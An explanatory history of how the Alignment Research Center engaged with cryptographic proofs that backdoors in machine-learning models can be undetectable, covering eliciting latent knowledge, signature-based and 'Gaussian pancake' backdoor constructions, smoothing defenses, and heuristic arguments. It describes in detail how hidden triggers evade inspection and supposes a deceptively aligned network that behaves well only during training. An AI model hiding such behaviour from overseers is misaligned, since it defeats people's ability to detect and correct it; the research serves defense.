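# How the Alignment Research Center took up cryptographic results on backdoors and obfuscation

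## The Alignment Research Center and the ideas it later brought together

In April 2022 a group of cryptographers proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a machine-learning model can hide a flaw in it that no efficient inspection will find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was then looking for ways to catch hidden misbehavior by examining how a model computes its outputs. The proof seemed to rule out some methods of this kind. In 2024 ARC's researchers responded with theorems about what a defender can still do.

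### The center and its founder

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, left that company in January 2021. On 26 April he introduced ARC in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021). He was its only researcher, and he worked only on the theory of alignment, or how to train AI systems that are honest and helpful and do not manipulate their users. ARC's aim was unusually strict even for an AI safety group, because it wanted methods that would keep working however the models turned out to work inside and "regardless of how far we scaled up ML", as it wrote in *ARC is hiring!*, a recruiting post for early 2022. A visitor who spent two weeks there recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ARC had a reputation for being more theoretical and abstract than the rest of the field.

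For a time ARC also housed ARC Evals, a team that tested what existing language models could do when left to act on their own. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it renamed itself METR. It is now a separate nonprofit. The work on backdoors and obfuscation came from ARC's theory team.

ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked on cryptography as a student at MIT, where he wrote a long paper with the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson on money that nobody can counterfeit. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and around 1970 the physicist Stephen Wiesner proposed banknotes that exploit this, but only the issuing bank could check them. *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces* (Aaronson and Christiano, 2012) proposed banknotes that anyone could check. The bank secretly picks a random subspace A, of dimension n/2, in the space of n-bit strings.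 The banknote is a quantum state that combines all the members of A with equal weight. To check it, a merchant tests for membership in A, applies a Fourier transform, tests for membership in the subspace orthogonal to A, and transforms back. Only the genuine state is certain to pass. Aaronson and Christiano proved that a counterfeiter who can use the two membership tests only as sealed boxes, seeing their answers but not how they work, needs a number of queries exponential in n.

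Real banks cannot hand out sealed boxes. They would have to publish the membership tests as programs that people can run without learning A, so Aaronson and Christiano disguised A as the common zeros of a set of random polynomials. *Cryptanalysis of Three Quantum Money Schemes* (2022) gives an efficient quantum algorithm for the problem whose difficulty was supposed to protect this disguise. The attack does not affect the sealed-box theorem, which Aaronson's lecture notes, *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016), present as a standard result. A program that anyone can run and nobody can usefully read is, in essence, an obfuscated program, so Christiano had encountered the difficulty of obfuscation a decade before ARC took it up.

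He then took a doctorate in the theory group at Berkeley, according to METR's staff page *Paul Christiano*; Christiano himself gives the subject as statistical learning theory, the study of when a rule can be inferred from examples. Both halves of this training matter later, since ARC's theorems of 2024 combine learning theory with cryptography. His background suggests that he could read the cryptographers' results as a colleague would, but it doesn't show that ARC, which he founded, already knew them.

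### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out the problem that ARC's later work was meant to solve. Their example is a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. A neural network predicts what the camera will show after the machinery carries out a sequence of actions. A search procedure tries many sequences, and the system carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to human judges. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the network must have accounted for the swap or the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. The problem is how to extract that information from the network.

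An obvious remedy is to train an add-on, which they called a reporter, that reads the network's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, and two very different reporters would fit those answers equally well:

- A *direct translator* converts what the network has worked out into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

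The two agree on every scene that people judge correctly, so performance in training cannot distinguish them. They differ when a plan is subtle enough to fool a human observer, because the simulator will report that the diamond is still there after it has gone. If the people labeling the training scenes sometimes make mistakes, the simulator even scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes.

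ARC worked on this as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The method fails unless the builder can show that the situation is incoherent. For example, the builder suggests that a person operate the vault, stage deceptions that other people would miss, and label the results truthfully. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better human observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of. This reporter also passes the training, but it misses a trick that depends on physics no human understands. Christiano and colleagues played several such rounds without finding a method that the breaker couldn't defeat. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for outside ideas, ARC described the problem as "unsolved in the worst case" and granted that the bad cases might never come up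 in practice.

The breaker only has to describe a situation that is possible, not one that is likely. In the main test case, both the network and the human judges reason with tidy diagrams of linked probabilities. The report concedes that no real system would be so neat, but argues that nothing in the case is logically inconsistent or physically impossible, so a method that is meant to always work has to work there too. This strict standard reflects a worry that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to invent a replacement.

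Christiano had explained the approach at more length in *My research methodology*. One of his failure stories there has an AI system that models the world atom by atom. He found this version impossible because the computer would have to simulate itself, but he still counted a version in which the system's model of the world was coarser and merely alien. He compared the method to theoretical computer science, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn exactly why they cannot. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. He also allowed an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments mattered. According to the Alignment Research Center's website, the method may miss strategies that exploit some helpful structure in realistic models.

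A cryptographic construction could be a problem for ARC because these rules let the breaker propose a model with a flaw that would not exist unless somebody had deliberately used careful mathematics to hide it. An engineer can dismiss such a flaw, but ARC has to either find a better method or explicitly make an assumption about real training that excludes the model.

Christiano expected weaker evidence of security in alignment than he had called for in cryptography. In 2012 he and Aaronson had urged designers of quantum money not to be satisfied with "we tried to break it and failed." For alignment he expected at best some convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a hole, and he named the vagueness of the problem as a reason for doubt. A "plausible story" has no formal definition, but a backdoor does, which makes backdoors a natural place to turn the builder's game into mathematics.

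### Backdoors, triggers and deceptive alignment

A *backdoor* is a change to a model that alters its behavior on inputs containing a secret *trigger* and leaves it almost the same on all others. For example, a contractor could deliver a spam filter that sorts mail correctly, except that it lets through any message containing a particular twelve-character string, which is the trigger. The customer could test the filter on a million ordinary messages and find nothing wrong.

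The customer has two chances to catch the contractor. *Static detection* means examining the filter before any suspicious message arrives and deciding whether it has a backdoor. *Run-time detection* means deciding whether a message that has just arrived is triggering a backdoor. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* makes this distinction and predicts that run-time detection will prove "radically easier". The reason is that at run time the customer already has the trigger and only has to recognize it.

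*Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave otherwise later. ARC gives the example of a network that predicts videos but chooses its outputs by how many paperclips it expects to result. During training, this leads it to predict accurately, because the developers would replace it if it didn't. Once in use, the same criterion leads it to make false predictions that help a robot rebellion and so, eventually, paperclip production. Nobody planted this behavior, but whatever the network uses to detect that training is over acts as the trigger, and the developer faces much the same question as the owner of the spam filter. The quality of the analogy is disputed, and the theorems alone do not settle it.

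### One-way functions, pseudorandom functions and obfuscation

Cryptographers call a computation *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They call a probability *negligible* if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. Most of their guarantees have the form "no efficient attacker succeeds with more than negligible probability", which does not cover attackers with unlimited time.

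A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of cryptography assumes they do.

A *pseudorandom function* has a secret key, and no efficient observer without the key can tell the function from a random one, even after seeing its outputs on many inputs of the observer's choice. In Wiesner's quantum money scheme, for example, the bank had to store a random secret for every banknote in circulation. In 1982 Wiesner and three coauthors replaced this database with a pseudorandom function, so that the bank keeps a single key and computes each note's secret from its serial number. A counterfeiter with exponential time could work out the key,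 but an efficient counterfeiter who broke the scheme would have found a way to tell the function from a random one, which the definition rules out. Cryptographers know how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, and assuming that either exists is equivalent to assuming that the other does.

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can make sense of it. Ideally, a person holding the rewritten program could learn nothing from it beyond what they could learn by running it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no general method achieves this ideal in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 conference paper. The simplest form of the argument uses two programs and two secret strings, α and β. Program C outputs β when given α, and zero otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input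 and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β. Anyone who holds code for both, however scrambled, can feed C to D and get a 1. If C is replaced with a program that always outputs zero, D returns 0. A person who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to guess α to notice the replacement, so the code always reveals something that input-output access does not.

Barak and his coauthors suggested weaker goals that their proof leaves open. The one that matters here is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO. It is an efficient method of rewriting circuits (programs laid out as networks of logic gates) that preserves what each circuit computes and meets one further condition. Take any two circuits C₀ and C₁ of equal size with C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every input x. Then for every efficient observer A, the difference

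|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]|

must be negligible. One circuit might compute (x + 1)(x − 1) and another x² − 1, padded with idle gates to the same size. After obfuscation no efficient observer can tell which formula the engineer started from.

For years it was unclear whether iO was possible. Every proposed construction relied on a new assumption invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) built iO for all polynomial-size circuits from four assumptions that other researchers had introduced for other purposes. Two of these are that systems of linear equations become indistinguishable from random data when errors are added, with small errors throughout in one case and rare but large errors in the other. The third concerns pairs of algebraic groups commonly used in cryptography,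 and the fourth concerns a very simple kind of pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. The construction requires these problems to be hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. The existence of iO is therefore still conditional on these assumptions, which specialists have spent many years trying to break.

The guarantee is narrower than the word "obfuscation" suggests. iO does not hide a secret that follows from a program's behavior. The impossibility result also still applies, because Barak and colleagues constructed programs whose original source anyone can recover from *any* efficient program that computes the same function, including an iO-obfuscated version. Finally, the guarantee compares only circuits that agree on every input. A clean model and its backdoored version disagree on the triggers, so a proof that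 uses iO to hide a backdoor needs a further argument to cover those inputs.

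## April 2022: proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

In April 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Kim at Berkeley, Vinod Vaikuntanathan at MIT, and Or Zamir at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton proved that a backdoor can be undetectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), they hid one kind of backdoor with digital signatures and another by secretly biasing the random numbers used in training. Their proofs did not use obfuscation. Until then, researchers had mostly alternated between publishing ways to hide backdoors in machine learning and ways to find them, and nobody could prove that any of these methods would last. Vaikuntanathan said in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) that this reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that worked but had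 no general theory of why they were secure.

### Training by an untrusted company

In the paper's example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. As with the contractor's spam filter, tests on ordinary applications would not reveal a backdoor. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to change a few insignificant digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves their loans.

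How much the bank can check depends on why it hired Snoogle. A bank with no machine-learning staff gives Snoogle its data, accepts whatever kind of model it gets back, and judges the model by its outputs. A bank that only lacks computing power can specify the architecture and the training method, then examine every weight. Goldwasser and her coauthors studied both cases with the same definition of a backdoor.

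Let Train be an honest training algorithm, which takes data and returns a classifier h whose outputs are 1 and −1. A backdoor for Train consists of two efficient algorithms. Backdoor also returns a classifier, h̃, but it outputs a secret key as well. Activate takes this key and an input x, and produces an input x′ with

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where γ limits how far the input may move. The altered input x′ is the trigger. Every loan application therefore has its own trigger close by, whereas the spam filter described earlier had a single secret string.

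The backdoor is *undetectable* if, whatever the data, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns with more than negligible advantage. *Black-box* undetectability requires this only for detectors that submit inputs and read the outputs, while *white-box* undetectability requires it even for detectors that have the full model, including its weights. In both cases the backdoored model must be about as accurate as the honest one, because a drop in accuracy would reveal the backdoor. The detector never receives a suspect input, so the definition covers only static detection and leaves open whether the backdoor can be detected at run time.

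### A trigger that only the key-holder can make

The paper starts with a simple but flawed backdoor. Suppose each input is a long list of numbers. Snoogle divides the positions in the list into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. It adds a check to the model that counts the non-negative numbers in each group and compares the pattern of odd and even counts with the secret string. Any given input has only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of passing, but Snoogle can make it pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. The sign of one further number determines which answer the model then gives. However, anyone who reads the network can find the secret string, and anyone who collects enough of these altered inputs can work out how to make more.

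A *digital signature* fixes the second problem. A signature scheme has two matching keys. The owner of the secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. No efficient forger can produce a valid signature on a new message without the signing key, even after seeing signatures on many messages they chose. In 1988, Goldwasser and two colleagues published the first scheme with a full proof of security. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function.

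To plant the backdoor, Snoogle treats each input as having three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a stretch σ that is long enough to hold a signature. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The model contains only the verification key. To get a particular answer for a customer, Snoogle sets y accordingly, signs (w, y) with its secret key, and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

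The proof that testing cannot reveal the backdoor relies on the difficulty of forging signatures. The original and backdoored models agree on every input that doesn't contain a valid signature, so anyone without the signing key who finds an input on which the models differ has forged a signature. No efficient forger succeeds with more than negligible probability, so an efficient tester will almost certainly see only answers that the original model would also have given. Reading the code doesn't make it easier to find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the verification key is of no use for signing. A client who opens the model can therefore learn that it has a backdoor and still be unable to trigger it.

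The backdoor is also *non-replicable*: customers who have bought many triggers from Snoogle are no better at making new ones. Suppose a customer used purchased triggers to find a new way of fooling the model. Somebody with no access to Snoogle could generate a new pair of keys, put the new verification key into a copy of the model, and sell the customer triggers made with the new signing key. The customer can't forge signatures, so whatever they then find must exploit a weakness that the original model already had, and finding it didn't require Snoogle's triggers.

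This theorem applies to any classifier and any training procedure, and it assumes only that one-way functions exist. It does not guarantee that Snoogle's backdoor stays hidden from a client who looks inside the model. Kim told Quanta Magazine that the added check might just be Python code that "says 'If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different.'" The paper also shows how to write the check for one signature scheme as a four-layer neural network, which would look less out of place in a large model. But there is no proof that an inspector would miss it. A client who finds the verification key can use it to check each arriving input for a valid signature.

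Snoogle might try to hide the check by obfuscating the whole model. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that iO's guarantee is not strong enough by itself, and they left open whether a backdoor can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2022), which first appeared in 2021, had already combined iO with signatures to disguise a model that fits its training data perfectly and does no better than a coin toss on anything else. Its proof covers programs that disagree on some inputs. It shows that anyone who could tell the obfuscated programs apart could also work out a secret signature. However, the resulting model is visibly an obfuscated program and would not pass for the product of ordinary training.

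### Tampering only with the randomness

For the bank that prescribes the training method and inspects the weights, the main result concerns *random Fourier features*, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap substitute for more expensive statistical techniques. The trainer draws m random vectors g₁, …, gₘ, whose entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and m random offsets bᵢ between 0 and 1. The trainer then learns weights wᵢ from the data and classifies an input x by

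h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This is a neural network with one hidden layer. Training adjusts only the final weights wᵢ, and the hidden layer stays as the trainer first drew it.

Snoogle uses the client's data, architecture and training procedure exactly as instructed, changing only how it draws the vectors gᵢ. It picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is extremely close to a half-integer such as 1/2 or 7/2. The vectors look normally distributed in nearly every direction, but along k they form thin parallel layers, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

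To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds k to the input. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by 2π times a number close to a half-integer, which is nearly an odd multiple of π. Shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign, so

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + k⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

for every i at once. The whole sum changes sign, whatever the weights are, and so does the answer. Because the reversal is only approximate, it could fail on an input where the sum is almost zero. The theorem therefore assumes that the trained model is not too close to undecided on any valid input. If this assumption fails for some inputs, Snoogle may be unable to flip those, but the backdoor is no easier to detect.

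The secret vector k can be mostly zeros. For any constant c, Snoogle can choose k to have only about d^(1/c) nonzero entries and length 2d^(1/(2c)), where d is the number of entries in an input. If d is a million and c = 3, the trigger changes 100 entries. The pancakes then occupy only those 100 dimensions, and the other entries of each gᵢ are ordinary normal draws. This doesn't affect a theorem about polynomial time, but in practice a problem hidden in 100 dimensions may be much easier to solve than one hidden in a million.

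The proof relies on the hardness of a problem called *continuous learning with errors*, a relative of the noisy linear equations that Jain and colleagues used to build iO. An observer receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of normal draws and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either z is completely random, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction, e is a small random error, and γ is now a scaling factor of at least 2√d. The observer has to decide which. Joan Bruna and three colleagues had proved in 2021 that this is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, even for the worst possible lattice. Their reduction uses a quantum computer, so the theorem has to assume that the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers too. Much of the cryptography designed to survive quantum computers rests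 on the same assumption. If an observer keeps only the pairs in which z is close to 1/2, the remaining vectors y form pancakes, and the hardness carries over to them.

A simple reduction shows that access to the weights doesn't help detect the backdoor. Suppose an efficient inspector could recognize backdoored models. Given vectors of unknown origin, anyone could use them as the hidden layer, compute the final weights by running the client's training procedure on the client's data, and show the inspector the finished model. This produces exactly an honest model if the vectors came from the normal distribution, and exactly Snoogle's model if they were pancakes. The inspector could therefore tell pancakes from normal draws, which the assumption rules out. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor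 with ordinary numerical software and found no sign of it with a range of statistical tests, though these are only a few of the efficient tests the theorem covers.

The same plan works for another simple network, in which each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the model compares the average output with a threshold. Snoogle gives the random vectors slightly more variance along a secret direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the units respond more strongly and pushes the average over the threshold, so this backdoor can only turn a rejection into an approval. The paper only sketches the proof that this backdoor is undetectable. The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently tell a random graph from one in which somebody has connected every pair of nodes within a modest-sized group.

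### What the white-box theorems leave out

Both white-box constructions need a single hidden layer whose weights stay random. Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which might erase any pattern in the initial random values. Goldwasser and colleagues called their construction a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves that a model can be built to resist further training. If three copies of a network that gives yes-or-no answers vote on each input, changing any single weight affects at most one vote, so the majority stays the same and every derivative is zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then leaves the model unchanged. A client who tried to retrain the model would presumably notice this. The result also doesn't show that a pattern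 hidden in random weights would survive ordinary training.

The Fourier backdoor is also easy to copy. Anyone who has an application and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get k, then use k to trigger the backdoor on any other input. The client could also use k to expose Snoogle by showing that every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is suspiciously close to a half-integer.

It is also unclear how much advantage the key gives. Researchers already knew of *adversarial examples*, small changes to an input that fool an ordinary model and that anyone can search for. The 2022 paper argues that a backdoor is different because only the key-holder can use it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the paper never compares the key-holder with a skilled outsider, and report that in the Fourier construction an outsider can efficiently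 do better than the key-holder. The proof of undetectability still stands, but Snoogle's customers could work out for themselves what they would be paying for.

The bank could also stop Snoogle from choosing the random numbers, either by supplying them itself or by generating them jointly with Snoogle through a cryptographic coin-flipping protocol. Snoogle could then prove that it had run the agreed training procedure with those numbers, though producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach would defeat both white-box constructions, but it is little help to a bank that relies on Snoogle's expertise and has no training procedure to prescribe.

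The paper's theorems rule out detection by testing for every kind of classifier, and detection by inspection for two simple kinds. Its introduction goes further, concluding that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. The theorems also apply only to efficient detectors. An inspector with unlimited time and enough of the random vectors could search for the secret direction, which matters for the game that ARC analyzed in 2024, where computation is unlimited.

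The results cast doubt on any plan to certify that a finished model is safe from adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples, and someone finds a white-box undetectable backdoor for it. No efficient test could then tell a clean model from a backdoored one that has an adversarial example near every input, so any efficient procedure that reliably certified the clean model would also certify the backdoored one.

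### Averaging the backdoor away

The client can still defend itself when an input arrives, without finding out whether the model has a backdoor. Zamir compared this to using hand sanitizer, which works whether or not you know your hands are dirty. The paper's method evaluates the model at many random points around the input and averages the answers. ARC later built on this idea of defending at run time.

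In symbols, the client replaces h with

H(x) = E[h(x + t)],

where t is random noise, normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and E is the average over that noise. The method applies to models whose outputs lie on a scale from −1 to 1, such as a score for a loan application. A strict yes-or-no classifier has to jump somewhere, so inputs near the jump will always have close neighbors with the opposite answer.

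For any such h, however malicious its maker, the paper gives the bound

|H(x) − H(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖.

If the distance between x and y is small compared with σ, the clouds of noisy points around them overlap almost completely, so the two averages are nearly the same. A trigger close to an ordinary input therefore gets nearly the same score as that input.

It is harder to show that H is still accurate. For this, the theorem assumes that the correct score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, and that inputs are spread uniformly over some region. Under these conditions, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error. The client can also measure H's accuracy directly on its own data, and the protection against small triggers holds even if the correct score changes more sharply than the theorem assumes. Earlier experiments by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues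 suggest that several ordinary networks remain accurate under this kind of averaging.

The client can't compute the average exactly, but can estimate it by sampling. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the input, though it can be large. By the paper's bound, about 106,000 evaluations are enough to get within 0.01 of the true average 99 percent of the time.

A larger σ protects against larger triggers but reduces accuracy. In the paper's example, the model's average error is ε, the true function is smooth enough that L is at most d^(−3/4), and the client sets σ to εd^(1/4). The error then rises to at most 3ε, and an attacker has to change on the order of √d bits of the input to move the score by more than a quarter. But the constants are so unfavorable that, with ε = 0.1 and bits written as 1 and −1, the bound rules out a single flipped bit moving the score that much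 only once inputs have about nine billion entries.

The client also has to know roughly how large the triggers are. If Snoogle knows the noise level σ, it can plant a backdoor whose triggers move the input further than the noise does. It can also protect the signature with an error-correcting code so that it stays readable under moderate noise. In the worst case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

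## 2022: heuristic arguments and the center's own interest in backdoors

Averaging protects the bank even if nobody understands how Snoogle's model reaches its answers. ARC instead hoped to catch hidden misbehavior by explaining how a model produces its outputs. In November 2022, seven months after the cryptographers' theorem, it published a paper on what might count as an explanation of a computation. A post later that month proposed using such explanations to notice when a model gives a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason, with backdoors as the first test problem.

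### Estimates that a new argument can overturn

It may be infeasible to formally prove even simple facts about small neural networks. Interpretability researchers usually look for explanations that people can understand, but some networks may not have one. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed a third option, which is to use arguments that a computer can check as it would a proof, but that may turn out to be wrong.

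They started from a habit of mathematicians, who estimate the chance that two events both happen by multiplying the two probabilities when they know nothing about how the events are related. This is the *presumption of independence*, which the mathematician Terence Tao had described in much the same terms in 2012. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N and infinitely many overall, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many.

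The same reasoning wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. One of any two neighboring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimate was a default that no longer holds once somebody notices this connection. For primes that differ by 2, the known connections raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

Fermat's last theorem shows how such corrections change an estimate. The presumption of independence alone gives a 2.8 percent chance that two fourth powers ever add up to another fourth power. Checking small cases lowers this to 2.3 percent, and allowing for common factors lowers it to 1.4 percent. Two facts about how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 2.2 percent. For cubes, the default estimate is that a solution almost certainly exists. But an old identity turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution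 comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

A *heuristic estimator* would do for such arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes the definition of a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a number, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), which is its best estimate of X given those arguments. With no arguments, it returns a default. One valid proof settles a question for good, but a heuristic argument only points out connections that somebody has noticed so far, so the estimator has to combine several arguments and revise its estimate when a new one undermines an earlier assumption.

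### Six properties and a missing one

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so that Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) for any fixed set of arguments.
- The estimator respects proofs. If somebody can prove that X is not negative, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at zero or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
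- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments also leaves it unchanged.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X) · Ẽ(Y).

They knew of no estimator that had all six. One simple candidate is the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds for X. Suppose A and B are bits about which nobody can prove anything. This estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four quantities always add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

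The list doesn't require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimator initially estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has made the estimate worse.

Anyone who wants to mislead the estimator can choose such arguments. For some infinite sums, a person could push the estimate up or down forever, and letting two opponents take turns doesn't solve the problem. The researchers hoped this happens only with badly behaved quantities. In ordinary cases, they wanted a good argument to settle the estimate, so that no further arguments, however misleading, could move it much. If this hope is wrong, they wrote, the entire project is in question.

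### Covariance propagation, with an example

Take three random bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let A = x₁ AND x₂ and B = x₁ AND x₃. Each of A and B is 1 with probability 1/4. Both are 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. The probability would be 1/16 if A and B were independent, but they share x₁.

The *covariance* of two quantities is the error that the presumption of independence makes about their product:

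Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y].

The paper's appendix describes an algorithm, *covariance propagation*, that goes through a circuit gate by gate and estimates the average of each gate's output and its covariance with every earlier one. It applies to circuits that add and multiply, and for bits AND is the same as multiplication. When the algorithm reaches a gate that multiplies Y by Z, it estimates the new gate's covariance with any earlier quantity W as

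Cov(YZ, W) = Cov(Y, W) · E[Z] + Cov(Z, W) · E[Y].

In the example, each bit has an average of 1/2, and its covariance with itself is 1/4. Different input bits have zero covariance. The rule then gives

Cov(A, x₁) = 1/4 · 1/2 + 0 = 1/8, and

Cov(A, B) = Cov(A, x₁) · 1/2 + Cov(A, x₃) · 1/2 = 1/16 + 0 = 1/16.

Adding this covariance to the default estimate of 1/16 gives 1/8, the correct answer.

For a circuit with n gates, tracking every pair takes about n² steps. To save time, the algorithm can track only the pairs it is given and treat all other covariances as zero. A heuristic argument is then a list of pairs. In the example, a list containing (x₁, x₁), (A, x₁) and (A, B) is the formal version of noticing that A and B share a bit.

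Covariances can miss a relationship among three quantities. Let X and Y be random bits, and let Z be 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances between them are zero, and a person who knew only this would put the chance that all three are 1 at 1/8. In fact it never happens. The *third cumulant* measures what the pairs leave out:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

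Here it equals −1/8, which is the correction needed. Similar formulas define cumulants for four or more quantities. In *cumulant propagation*, an argument can list groups of any size, and the algorithm treats every cumulant outside the list as zero. This generalizes the presumption of independence, because a group is treated as having no joint interaction unless the argument lists it.

Of the six properties, cumulant propagation lacks only respect for proofs, but the consequences are serious. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and somebody has pointed out that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9. Nobody has mentioned X and Z together, so the algorithm sets Cov(X, Z) to zero. It then estimates

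E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although the square of a real number is never negative. In fact X and Z must be closely related if both follow Y so closely. A similar fault gives some Boolean circuits probabilities below 0 or above 1.

Replacing the negative number with zero would discard the information behind it, and a simple version of this fix breaks linearity. A better fix sets Cov(X, Z) to 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, which is what it would be if X and Z were related only through Y. This gives an estimate of 0.42. The algorithm could also track every pair with moderately more computation. For larger groups of quantities, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix that avoided an exponential slowdown. They judged their algorithm inadequate and made finding a better one the priority for this part of their research.

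### Why sampling is not an explanation

Running a circuit on random inputs is a much easier way to estimate how often it outputs 1, but distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² this way takes about 2²⁵⁶ runs. A good heuristic argument might do it quickly. ARC cared about such tiny probabilities because a disastrous failure might be too rare to appear in any test.

Sampling also doesn't show why the circuit behaves as it does. If a thousand random inputs all give 1, something about the circuit must cause this, but the experimenter doesn't know what. Christiano and colleagues called reasoning from samples *inductive*. They wanted *deductive* arguments, which start from the circuit's definition and work forward to its behavior, as a proof does.

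They illustrated the difference with obfuscation. Sampling works just as well on an obfuscated circuit, but proving that such a circuit always outputs 1 requires undoing the obfuscation. A footnote sketches why, using iO. Let C be a circuit that always outputs 1, and let C′ be a copy that outputs 0 only on the solution, if there is one, to a puzzle built from a one-way function. If the puzzle has no solution, C and C′ agree everywhere, so iO makes their obfuscated forms indistinguishable. Nobody can efficiently tell solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones, so the obfuscated forms must also be indistinguishable when C′ outputs 0 somewhere. Anyone who could efficiently find a proof that the obfuscated C always outputs 1 could tell the two apart, since no such proof exists for a C′ that sometimes outputs 0.

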